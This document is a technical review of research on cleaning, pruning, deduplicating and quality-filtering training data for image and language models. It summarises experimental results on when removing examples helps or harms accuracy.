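Preference data for language models is a two-class problem of this kind. Each item has a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer a person or model preferred, and fine-tuning makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four such datasets. The most consistent method used six reward models, which score answers, and removed every pair where most of them gave the answer labelled as preferred the lower score. This raised the fine-tuned model's average score on all four datasets. Flipping the labels of those pairs instead raised it on one dataset and lowered it on the other three.

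Flipping did badly partly because many flagged items had problems other than a wrong label. Yeh and Li examined 50 of them and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, for which neither answer was much good. They put the best removal rate at 20 to 30 percent. But with a different detector, removing 10 to 40 percent of one dataset lowered the average score, and the score fell further as more was removed. A reward model assigned these scores, so they may be biased towards data that other reward models had selected.

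### Wrong answers in language-model training

Developers often fine-tune language models on worked solutions to mathematics or programming problems, and many discard solutions with a wrong final answer. Discarding them can make the model worse. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 solutions with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. The model trained on all 1,000 scored 50.0 percent on AIME25, a set of competition problems, and the one trained on correct solutions scored 43.3 percent. On HMMT25, another competition, the scores were 53.3 and 33.3 percent. The filter had mostly removed long solutions to hard problems, so the second model had less practice with those. It also had fewer than half as many examples. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the difference in scores there is two problems.

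*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found that 50 solutions with wrong answers were about as effective for teaching a model to reason as 50 with correct answers. This is probably because the model learns from every token of a solution, and most of the steps can be valid even when the answer is wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong answers could teach a model more than correct solutions written by people, possibly because the model-written ones are closer in style to what the model already produces.

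Removal helped in other studies. In *NaturalReasoning* (2025), fine-tuning worked better after dropping questions where a stronger model's response disagreed with the reference answer, even though this left much less data. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that removing incorrect programming solutions improved first-try scores on three benchmarks, but did little for the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. But *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a project in which discarding every program that failed its tests could make the model worse.

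Wrong answers do a different kind of damage in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. An error in the answer key or the checker rewards a wrong result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write programs and inverted the test results at random for some groups of attempts. Inverting a fraction $p$ of the results multiplies the average training signal by $1-2p$, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's formula. With 20 percent inverted, the average score was within one point of training without errors, although the data are consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

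Errors by a real judge can be worse. When a small language model replaced the checking program, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. With a larger judge, it was 0.871. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, and the small one made more errors as well as different ones, so the drop can't be attributed to systematic errors alone.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) introduced systematic errors by replacing right answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Replacing up to 30 percent of answers changed the results little in most settings. However, one model fitted the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests memorisation.

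Some earlier experiments suggested that models learn nearly as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one dataset of supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16 percent were right. After they removed those, training on the remaining wrong answers gave 8 to 10 percent lower accuracy than training on clean data. When only a tenth of the answers were wrong, accuracy was about 1.5 percent lower.

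Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in 600 examples of turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Five models trained on the corrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 percent more accurate than the same models trained on the original. This gain came from correcting the faulty examples rather than removing them, which would have left only 228.

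## Removing correct examples that are redundant or harmful

Correct examples also differ in how much a model can learn from them. A collection of a million animal photographs may include thousands of nearly identical pictures of dogs on lawns, and the last of them adds almost nothing. Removing training examples based on a score of difficulty, redundancy or influence is usually called data pruning. Most developers prune to save computation and are satisfied if accuracy stays the same. In a few experiments, though, deleting correct examples raised accuracy.

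### Scoring how difficult an example is

A network usually trains on each image many times. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network classified an image correctly on one pass and incorrectly on the next, which they call a forgetting event. On CIFAR-10, 31 percent of the training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs once the network had learned them. On the easier MNIST digits, 92 percent had none. Images with no forgetting events tend to be obvious, such as a plane against a clear sky. Toneva and colleagues could remove the 30 percent of CIFAR-10 images or 80 percent of MNIST images with the fewest forgetting events with almost no change in accuracy. Removing CIFAR-10 images at random lowered accuracy quickly.

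This ranking took about 75 passes through CIFAR-10 to become stable. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed a score that needs only a few passes. It measures the size of the network's error early in training:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, $y$ is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over networks with different starting weights. A dog photograph scores 0.14 if the network gives 0.9 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox", and 0.99 if it gives 0.3 to "dog" and 0.7 to "fox". Paul and colleagues averaged scores over ten networks, deleted the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10, and got slightly better accuracy than with the full set. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they could delete a quarter and lose at most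 one percent in accuracy.

Paul and colleagues originally reported that a related score, based on how strongly an example would shift the weights, worked even when computed before any training. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed their results overall but not that one, which came from a bug in a software library. Paul and colleagues corrected their paper.

Both scores are also high for mislabeled examples. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels, the images forgotten most often were mostly those with changed labels. Paul and colleagues found that dropping a small number of the highest-scoring images raised accuracy, and that this helped more when they added wrong labels. A developer who keeps the hard examples may therefore get a better model by removing the few hardest ones.

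Sorscher and colleagues developed a difficulty score that needs no labels. A network trained without labels turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. An algorithm groups the lists into clusters, and an image's difficulty is its distance from the nearest cluster centre. The dogs on lawns would be close to a centre, and a dog in a spacesuit would be far from one. Because the images don't need labels, a developer could use this score on very large collections from the web. Removing near-copies of web pages, a routine step in building training sets for language models, relies on a similar idea.

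### When to keep hard examples and when to keep easy ones

Sorscher and colleagues used a simplified setting called a teacher-student model to work out mathematically which examples to keep. The teacher has $N$ fixed weights, written $T$, and labels each random input $x$ as $+1$ if the weighted sum $T\cdot x$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The student has the same form and must learn the weights from $P$ labelled examples. The result depends on the number of examples per weight, $\alpha = P/N$.

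To rank the examples, the developer briefly trains a trial student with weights $J$ and computes each example's margin:

$$m = y\,(J\cdot x)$$

An example with a large margin is easy because it is on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes and far from it, while one with a small margin is hard. The developer keeps the fraction $f$ of examples with the smallest margins and trains a new student on them.

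With randomly chosen examples, the student's error falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so halving the error takes twice the data. Most new examples are far from the boundary, where a student that has learned the rough rule already classifies them correctly. Hard examples, which are close to the boundary, are more informative because they help locate it exactly. But a student with little data hasn't yet learned the rough rule, and hard examples are of little help in learning it. In theory, it is therefore better to keep hard examples when data is abundant and easy ones when it is scarce. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an image network on subsets of CIFAR-10.

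If a developer keeps a fixed fraction of the hardest examples as the collection grows, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, but it eventually returns to the power law and falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$. To keep the faster rate, the developer has to discard a larger share as the collection grows. Each additional kept example then keeps adding useful information, and the error falls at least exponentially with the size of the kept set. This reduces training but not data collection, because the developer still has to collect the examples that are discarded.

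The trial student also has to be accurate. If its boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, so it misclassifies about 6 percent of inputs, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large collection brings no further gain. If the boundary is 20 degrees off, the limit is 46 percent.

### What pruning did on ImageNet

Sorscher and colleagues compared the scores on ImageNet, which is much larger than CIFAR-10. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. By this measure, a network trained on the full set scored 90.8 percent, and networks trained on pruned sets had these scores:

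| Score used to choose images | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorisation | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Distance from cluster centre | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Early error, 20 networks | 90.3 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 88.7 |
| Forgetting events | 90.4 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| Number of models that misclassify the image | 89.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 88.5 |

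An image's memorisation score is how much having it in the training set raises the chance that the network labels it correctly. Using this score to choose which fifth of ImageNet to remove lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, compared with one point for random removal. Repeated runs of one set-up varied by about half a point either way, so the smaller loss could be noise. No pruned set in the comparison beat the full one, and one of the scores tested did worse than random choice at three of the four sizes. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so those with fewer images repeated them more often and pruning saved no computation. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may be hard to prune because its makers had already filtered out uninformative images.

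Pruning worked better when the network had already trained on other data. A network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet was at least as accurate on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on a well-chosen tenth of the training set as after fine-tuning on all of it. In another test, pretraining on half of ImageNet gave the same CIFAR-10 accuracy as pretraining on all of it.

### Why scores fail when little is kept

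Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, found that the advantage of pruning by difficulty score over random removal can reverse. They tested three scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they kept 30 percent of the images or less, networks trained on images chosen by score generally did worse than those trained on the same number of random images, although one score came close to random choice in some settings.

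Keeping only the examples with high error can harm a model because the kept set no longer resembles the original. Suppose that 90 percent of the blurry orange animals in a dataset are foxes and 10 percent are dogs, and that nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A well-trained network gives each one a probability of 0.9 for "fox", so its error is 0.1 on the foxes and 0.9 on the dogs. A developer who keeps only images with an error above 0.5 will keep all the dogs and none of the foxes. Every label is correct, but a network trained on these images will learn that blurry orange animals are dogs. Collecting more photographs doesn't help because the same threshold would remove the new foxes too.

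In simulated data with two classes, Ayed and Hayou found that when they kept only 20 percent of the examples, the label that had been rare in each region became the common one. They also proved that, for large enough networks and any pruning score that depends on the label, keeping less than a certain share of the data produces a worse model than random pruning does, even with unlimited data. The proof requires that some inputs can have either label. In the teacher-student model of Sorscher and colleagues, every input has only one possible label, so this reversal can't happen.

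Pruning with a score that ignores labels avoids the reversal but still removes whole regions of the data, and the network's outputs there can be arbitrary. Ayed and Hayou prove that any score of this general kind does worse than random removal on some data. In their simulations, pruning beat the power law when a simple linear rule determined the labels, but it did badly with either of two more complicated rules when they kept 20 percent of the data or less.

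They also propose a partial remedy, which is to reserve some of the kept set for random examples and give these more weight. Suppose a developer keeps 20 percent of a collection, made up of the hardest 18 percent and a random 2 percent. The random examples represent everything outside the hardest 18 percent, so each counts 41 times. In a simulation, this method needed only a half to a third as many examples as random removal to reach the same error, but random removal was better when they kept only 10 percent. On the image sets, the remedy consistently improved the results of removal by score when few examples were kept, but the best mix was hard to find and the advantage over random removal wasn't always significant.

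### Rare examples and the groups that lose most

The hardest examples include unusual ones that a network can only memorise. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured what these contribute. They used the memorisation score from the ImageNet comparison, which for example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\,i \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ in training set}\,] - \Pr[\,i \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ left out}\,]$$

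A typical photograph has a memorisation score near 0 because the network would label it correctly even without training on it. A score near 1 means that the network labels the image correctly only if it has trained on it. About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing these images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. Some of the memorised images were mislabelled, so the benefit of the useful ones outweighed the harm from the wrong labels.

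In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of images in which a memorised training image made a large difference to the model's accuracy on a test image of the same class. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2 percent of the training set, lowered overall test accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Almost all of the loss was on the 888 test images in the pairs, most of which depended on a single training image. Accuracy on those 888 images fell from 72 to 45 percent.

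This overstates what would happen on new photographs, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on the same test set. The strongest pairs were also mostly near-copies or photographs from one series, which a carefully built benchmark would not split between training and test sets. But more than 80 percent of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes. The result supports their explanation that many types of image are so rare that the training set has only one example of each. Such an example is hard to distinguish from a mislabeled one by its score, because both are hard to predict from the rest of the data.

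Feldman and Zhang expect methods that limit memorisation to do more harm to under-represented groups, because a network has fewer other examples of those groups to learn from. Evidence from pruning is limited. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning with any of the scores removed far more images from some ImageNet classes than from others, whether they deleted the easy images or the hard ones. They therefore kept at least half as many images in each class as equal removal would have left, and results were worse without this rule. When they kept 80 percent of the images, accuracy hardly changed on most classes but fell slightly on those the network already classified least accurately. These classes are kinds of animal and object, so the test provides little evidence about groups of people.

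### Measuring the effect of an example

An example's difficulty is an indirect guide to its usefulness. Leave-one-out measures usefulness directly, by training the model with and without the example and comparing the results. Results vary randomly between runs, so this takes a very large number of runs. By Feldman and Zhang's formula, reducing the error of each estimate to 0.1 for 50,000 examples would take about five million training runs.

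They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 instead, each on a random 70 percent of the images. Each image was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, so they could estimate its effect by comparing the two groups, using the same 4,000 networks for every image.

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. This older statistical method uses calculus to estimate how the trained weights would change if one example were missing. With $n$ training examples, removing example $z$ changes the loss on a test example $t$ by approximately

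$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z)$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss on an example, and $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. If the result is positive, $z$ was helping with $t$. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the change in the weights is small, and neither is certain for a large neural network.

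A datamodel is a simple formula fitted to the results of many training runs. For each test example, it assigns a number to every training example, and the sum of the numbers for the examples in a training set predicts the network's output on that test example. On CIFAR-10, *Datamodels* (2022) found that these sums almost perfectly predicted the average outputs of networks trained on new random subsets. But the sums can mislead a developer who removes a whole group of similar examples. For instance, removing all of a set of near-identical dog images would do serious damage, even though each image may have an effect close to zero.

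### Removing whole classes before transfer

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, improved a model by deleting data, using measured effects to choose what to delete. In transfer learning, a developer trains a network on a large source collection and then adapts it to a smaller target task. The researchers trained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and adapted each one to the target task. They defined a class's influence as the average probability of the right answer when the source collection included that class, minus the average when it did not.

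They removed half of the classes at a time because ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, and leaving out just one of them would probably change nothing. For CIFAR-10, which includes frogs and horses, the most helpful source classes included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse". "Bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" were among the most harmful. They then removed the most harmful classes and trained new networks, with these results for some of their 11 target tasks:

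| Target task | All of ImageNet | Harmful classes removed | Only related classes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 83.4 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Cars | 39.6 | 40.6 | 21.7 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 38.4 | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| Flowers | 82.9 | 82.9 | not tested |

Accuracy rose on ten of the 11 tasks, and the median change across all 11 was a gain of 0.8 points. Each result is an average over ten runs, but it is also the best result from trying several different numbers of removed classes, so the gains are somewhat overstated. The last column shows networks trained only on classes that a dictionary of word meanings relates to the target. Except on pets, these networks did much worse than networks trained on all the classes, so many seemingly unrelated classes were helping.

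A class in the source dataset can do harm when the network applies what it learned from that class to the wrong images. The adapted network often labelled one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog "horse", and it did so less often after Jain and colleagues removed the class "sorrel horse" from the source dataset. But the same class helped with pictures of horses. They tested 26 pairs, each consisting of a class and an image it seemed to harm. Removing the class made correct predictions more frequent for 62 percent of the images and less frequent for 35 percent.

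Each gain in the table is for a single target task. The benefit was smaller when Jain and colleagues used the influences from CIFAR-10 to choose which classes to remove for other tasks. A general-purpose model has no single target task, so a class that is harmful for one use may be needed for another. Jain and colleagues also adjusted only the network's final layer during adaptation. Adjusting all the weights might itself correct some of the harm.

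Computing time is another obstacle. At half an hour each, the 7,540 networks took about 157 days on a single graphics processor. *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (2023) calls the method "prohibitively slow" and proposes a faster one that chooses source classes by matching them to the classes of the target task.

### When a part can beat the whole

Sorscher and colleagues mainly compare a pruned set with a random set of the same size, so their theory shows how to remove data with less loss of performance. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) ask when a pruned set beats the full set. In their model, one rule labels the training examples and another selects which to keep, and either can differ from the true rule. They derive a formula for the error of a simple linear model trained on the selected examples.

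When data is abundant and the rule for selecting examples is excellent, it is best to keep the hard examples if the labels are nearly perfect and the easy ones if the labels are poor. Easy examples are better in the second case because a labelling rule that is slightly off makes its mistakes close to the boundary, where the hard examples are.

Dohmatob and colleagues then compared four cases, with little or much data and with good or poor labels. Keeping only hard examples beat using everything only when data was abundant and the labels were good. In the other three cases, the full collection was best. However, the stated settings for the favourable case are inconsistent. With perfect labels, the labelling rule and the true rule are the same, yet the paper gives the selecting rule a different angle to each. Part of the gain may also come from fitting the labels $+1$ and $-1$ with squared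 error, which penalises an output of 3 for an easy positive example even though the classification is right.

They found a similar switch on ImageNet, where a network labeled the images and chose which to keep. Keeping easy examples worked better when this network had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the latter case, the resulting model was almost as good as one trained on the true labels. Pruning also helped when they retrained a network on its own labels several times. Accuracy fell from round to round if they used all the images, but held steady if they used only hard ones with valid labels.

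### Small sets for teaching reasoning

Some developers fine-tune language models on about a thousand carefully chosen worked solutions instead of tens of thousands. Two well-known examples from 2025 are LIMO (short for "less is more") and s1. Dohmatob and colleagues collected published results for versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on the AIME mathematics competition. The first column of scores is for the whole 2024 competition, and the second is for hard AIME questions only:

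| Worked solutions used in fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | Hard AIME questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 56.7 | 28.4 |
| 2,000 | not given | 35.4 |
| 10,000 | not given | 52.1 |
| 59,000 | 53.3 | not given |
| 114,000 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| 1 million | not given | 64.9 |

On the competition as a whole, the s1 developers' model scored 56.7 percent when trained on 1,000 solutions and 53.3 percent when trained on the 59,000 from which they had chosen them. The difference is only one problem out of 30, so the result is good evidence that the other 58,000 solutions added little, but weak evidence that they did harm.

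On the hard questions, larger sets were usually much better, and the model trained on a million solutions scored more than twice as high as the one trained on 1,000. Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain this contrast. They argue that the model could already do most of the ordinary problems, so a few difficult examples were enough to refine its skills, but it still had to learn to solve the hard ones. They did not measure this, and the sets also came from different sources, which may be why 114,000 solutions did worse than 10,000. A developer who tested a small set only on the whole competition could miss a large loss on the hardest problems and conclude that the discarded solutions were useless.

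## Filtering web text for quality

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, too many to choose by hand, and most of them come from the web. Raw web text is full of menus, adverts, garbled characters and pages generated from templates. Developers discard almost all of it because they expect filtering to produce a better model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a public collection, DCLM-Baseline, that keeps about 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent.

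### From web page to training text

Software first extracts the readable text from each page's HTML. Simple rules then remove obviously useless pages, a deduplication program removes copies, and a classifier scores the remaining pages. Finally, the developer sets the score a page needs to be kept. Some developers remove duplicates before applying the rules, but DCLM-Baseline applies the rules first, and the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) gives that as the usual order.

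Mohri and colleagues applied the DCLM filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted the tokens left:

| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| English-language filter alone | 28.2% |
| These and similar rules together (a copy of the RefinedWeb collection's method) | 13% |
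| The same rules, then deduplication and a quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

The stop-word rule removes pages that use common words such as "the" and "of" fewer than twice, such as lists of product codes. The repetition rule removes pages that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or phrases. Many pages fail several rules, so the combined rules leave more pages than the share removed by each rule would suggest. When Mohri and colleagues trained models on each version of the text with little computation, the raw text gave the worst results.

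### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, but most copies on the web differ slightly. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, give the example of flight adverts that are identical except for the cities and dates. They used two methods. One finds any run of 50 tokens that occurs in more than one place and deletes the extra occurrences. The other compares whole documents by breaking each into overlapping runs of five tokens and measuring how many the two documents share:

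$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of runs. C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, has 360 million documents, so comparing every pair would take about $6\times10^{16}$ comparisons. A method called MinHash instead gives each document a short signature, built so that similar documents tend to have matching parts. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, a pair becomes a candidate with probability

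$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

The chance that two documents are flagged as possible duplicates is 99.5 percent if their similarity is 0.8, 30 percent if it is 0.7, and less than 2 percent if it is 0.6. A slower program then compares the flagged pairs word by word.

The document method flagged 3 percent of the examples in C4 and 14 percent of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The 50-token method removed 7 percent of C4's tokens and 19 percent of RealNews's. One sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's makers had already removed duplicates with a simpler method.

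Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without its duplicates. After one pass through the data, 1.9 percent of the tokens that the ordinary model wrote without a prompt were in passages copied from its training text, compared with between 0.1 and 0.2 percent after deduplication. Deduplication did not make the model worse at predicting other text, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. On C4 test documents with no duplicates, perplexity was about the same. On Wikipedia text, removing the 50-token repeats lowered it by almost three points, while smaller models that differed only in their random starting weights varied by about one.

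Perplexity did rise on the roughly 4.6 percent of C4's test documents that had near-copies in the training set, because the new model had memorised fewer of them. A developer who tests on such documents could mistake the loss of memorised text for a loss of ability. Duplicates can distort scores a lot. An earlier model, for example, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on the others.

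Deduplication has limits. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that it cut memorisation from 3.6 to 1.2 percent of sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. It did not reduce memorisation of sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because it always misses some near-copies. Deduplication can also remove too much. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, removed every sample that shared 100 characters with another, which left only 21 billion of 178 billion tokens and did not improve average scores on 19 language tasks. Lee and colleagues removed far less and measured perplexity, so their result is compatible with this one.

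Uneven repetition seems to be worse than repeating everything equally. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also found that, in models with up to 344 million parameters, repeating part of the data wastes computation. But the paper warned that developers could use such results to justify deleting useful text in small languages because it looks repetitive.

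### Scoring documents by perplexity

Rules and deduplication are poor measures of whether a page is worth learning from. One way to score this is to compute each text's perplexity under an existing language model, called the reference model. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *When Less is More* for 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already passed the usual rules. They trained models with 124 million parameters on the texts with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so smaller sets were repeated more often.

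Training on the middle half of texts, ranked by perplexity under a reference model, lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97 percent compared with training on everything. Training on the middle 30 percent lowered it by 0.80 percent. The texts with the lowest perplexity made the worst training set. Two scores that take more compute to calculate, including one from image pruning that measures error early in training, did about as well as choosing texts at random.

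These gains are small, since a one percent fall in perplexity lowers the loss by only 0.01. With 1.5 billion parameters, training on the best pruned set lowered perplexity by 1.5 percent, but random pruning also beat the full set in at least one case. Deleting text at random shouldn't help, so part of the gain may be noise. There is stronger evidence that the model could do without half or more of its text, provided it trained for just as long.

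Muennighoff and colleagues made the opposite choice, keeping the quarter of their text with the lowest perplexity according to a model trained on Wikipedia, and average scores on the 19 tasks rose. Marion and colleagues instead measured how well a model predicted ordinary web pages. Text that resembles an encyclopaedia may prepare a model better for answering questions than for predicting the web.

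### Quality classifiers

Most developers now filter web text with a classifier. They collect a reference set of text they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or clear answers to questions, and train a small model to distinguish it from random web pages. They keep only the few percent of pages that score highest. DCLM-Baseline's reference set combines popular explanations from Reddit with a set of instructions and model-written answers. Its classifier uses fastText, a very fast program that represents a document by its words and short phrases.

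Another approach is to have a large language model rate documents. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *MiniCPM4* (2025) notes that classifiers based on language models generally perform better, but it uses fastText because that takes much less compute, which matters when there are billions of pages to score.

### A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, compared this kind of filtering with removing whole subjects. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one thing about the data each time. They started with C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, computer code and medical papers, and removed near-duplicates from both using the method of Lee and colleagues.

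For quality, they used the classifier that Google had built for its PaLM model, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. They tried four thresholds on C4, and one inverse filter that removed the best-scoring text instead. For subjects, they sorted the Pile into nine domains and left out one at a time. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on about 30 question sets from different fields. The changes below are relative to the model trained on the full collection:

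| Removed text | Text left | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| C4: lowest quality, loosest threshold | 91% | +2.5% |
| C4: lowest quality, second threshold | 84% | +1.0% |
| C4: lowest quality, third threshold | 73% | +1.2% |
| C4: lowest quality, strictest threshold | 46% | +0.7% |
| C4: highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Pile: social media | 99% | +0.4% |
| Pile: Wikipedia | 98% | −0.3% |
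| Pile: books | 93% | −2.7% |
| Pile: OpenWeb (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 93% | −1.4% |
| Pile: legal texts | 91% | −0.6% |
| Pile: academic papers | 87% | +0.2% |
| Pile: PubMed (medical papers) | 85% | −1.2% |
| Pile: code and mathematics | 81% | −0.1% |
| Pile: Common Crawl | 73% | −4.8% |

All four quality filters raised the average, even the one that removed more than half of the text. Seven of the nine domain removals lowered it, and filters for toxic text also lowered it in most cases. The amount of text removed was a poor guide to the effect. Three of the models trained on 73 percent of a collection, and the changes in their averages ranged from +1.2 to −4.8 percent. A quality filter removes the worst pages on every subject and leaves the better ones, whereas removing a domain discards its good text along with the bad.

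Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each row, so changes of less than a point could easily be chance, and we can't tell from the table which threshold is best. The two halves of the table also come from different collections. All the models trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens according to the published settings. That is roughly one pass through C4 and two through the most strictly filtered version, so repetition did the filtered models little harm.

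The averages combine very different results across fields. With the loosest quality threshold, scores rose by about 6 percent on biomedical and academic questions but fell by 2 percent on questions about books. With the strictest, the loss on books reached 6.7 percent. This pattern is odd because the classifier rates books highly and medical papers poorly. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single measure of quality can't predict which subjects will benefit.

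Of these cuts, removing PubMed is the closest to removing a dangerous subject. It lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8 percent, much more than the average. But removing Common Crawl lowered scores on the same questions by almost as much, 4.6 percent, and removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that a model can learn much of a subject without its specialist literature. That helps the retain domain when a developer removes a specialist source, but removing the source alone may leave much of the knowledge in place.

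### Do quality classifiers select for benchmarks?

A model trained on classifier-filtered text scores better on question sets, but this may be only because the filter selected text that resembles them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*) with models of 350 million parameters. They built classifiers from several reference sets and kept smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web collection, always with enough text to avoid repetition.

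Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter got stricter, and it rose most when ARC-Easy itself was the classifier's reference set. For most reference sets, the models at first got better at predicting the reference set and then got worse, although they should have improved if the classifier were finding text like that set. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the reference set than no filter.

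The formula for an ideal classifier's score explains the mismatch:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is how common a text like $x$ is in the reference set, and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ is how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind of text makes up 4 percent of the reference set and 2 percent of the web, and another makes up 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The first scores 0.67 and the second 0.91, so a strict filter keeps only the second, although it is rarer in the reference set. The filter tends to keep text that is unlike the rest of the web, and a model trained on that text does badly on the more ordinary parts of the reference set.

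Nait Saada and colleagues found that these unusual parts were the closest to the benchmarks. They conclude that the classifier in effect measures how well text matches the benchmarks. Training on high-scoring text did not in general make a model better at predicting lower-scoring text, which they think it should if the scores truly measured quality.

They still defend filtering. In one experiment, they used a classifier to build a reference set large enough to train on directly, then used that set to train a second classifier. A model trained on the 1 percent of text that the second classifier ranked highest scored 53.8 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for one trained on the reference set. They argue that filtering helps by removing bad text at scale, and that we shouldn't expect it to find a small subset of excellent text.

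Other evidence also suggests that the gains go beyond imitation of exams. The PaLM classifier learned from Wikipedia, books and websites rather than test questions, yet filtering with it raised scores in most fields. When Mohri and colleagues trained with little computation, filtering lowered the average loss on three collections of ordinary prose, though two of those were themselves filtered web text and the third was model-written. However, filtering lowered scores on book questions in the Pretrainer's Guide, so a developer whose users want help with fiction can't assume that a filter chosen for its science scores will suit them.

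### Why the best threshold depends on the training budget

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how much repeated text is worth. They express the result as the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

$$D' = U + 15\,U\left(1-e^{-R/15}\right)$$

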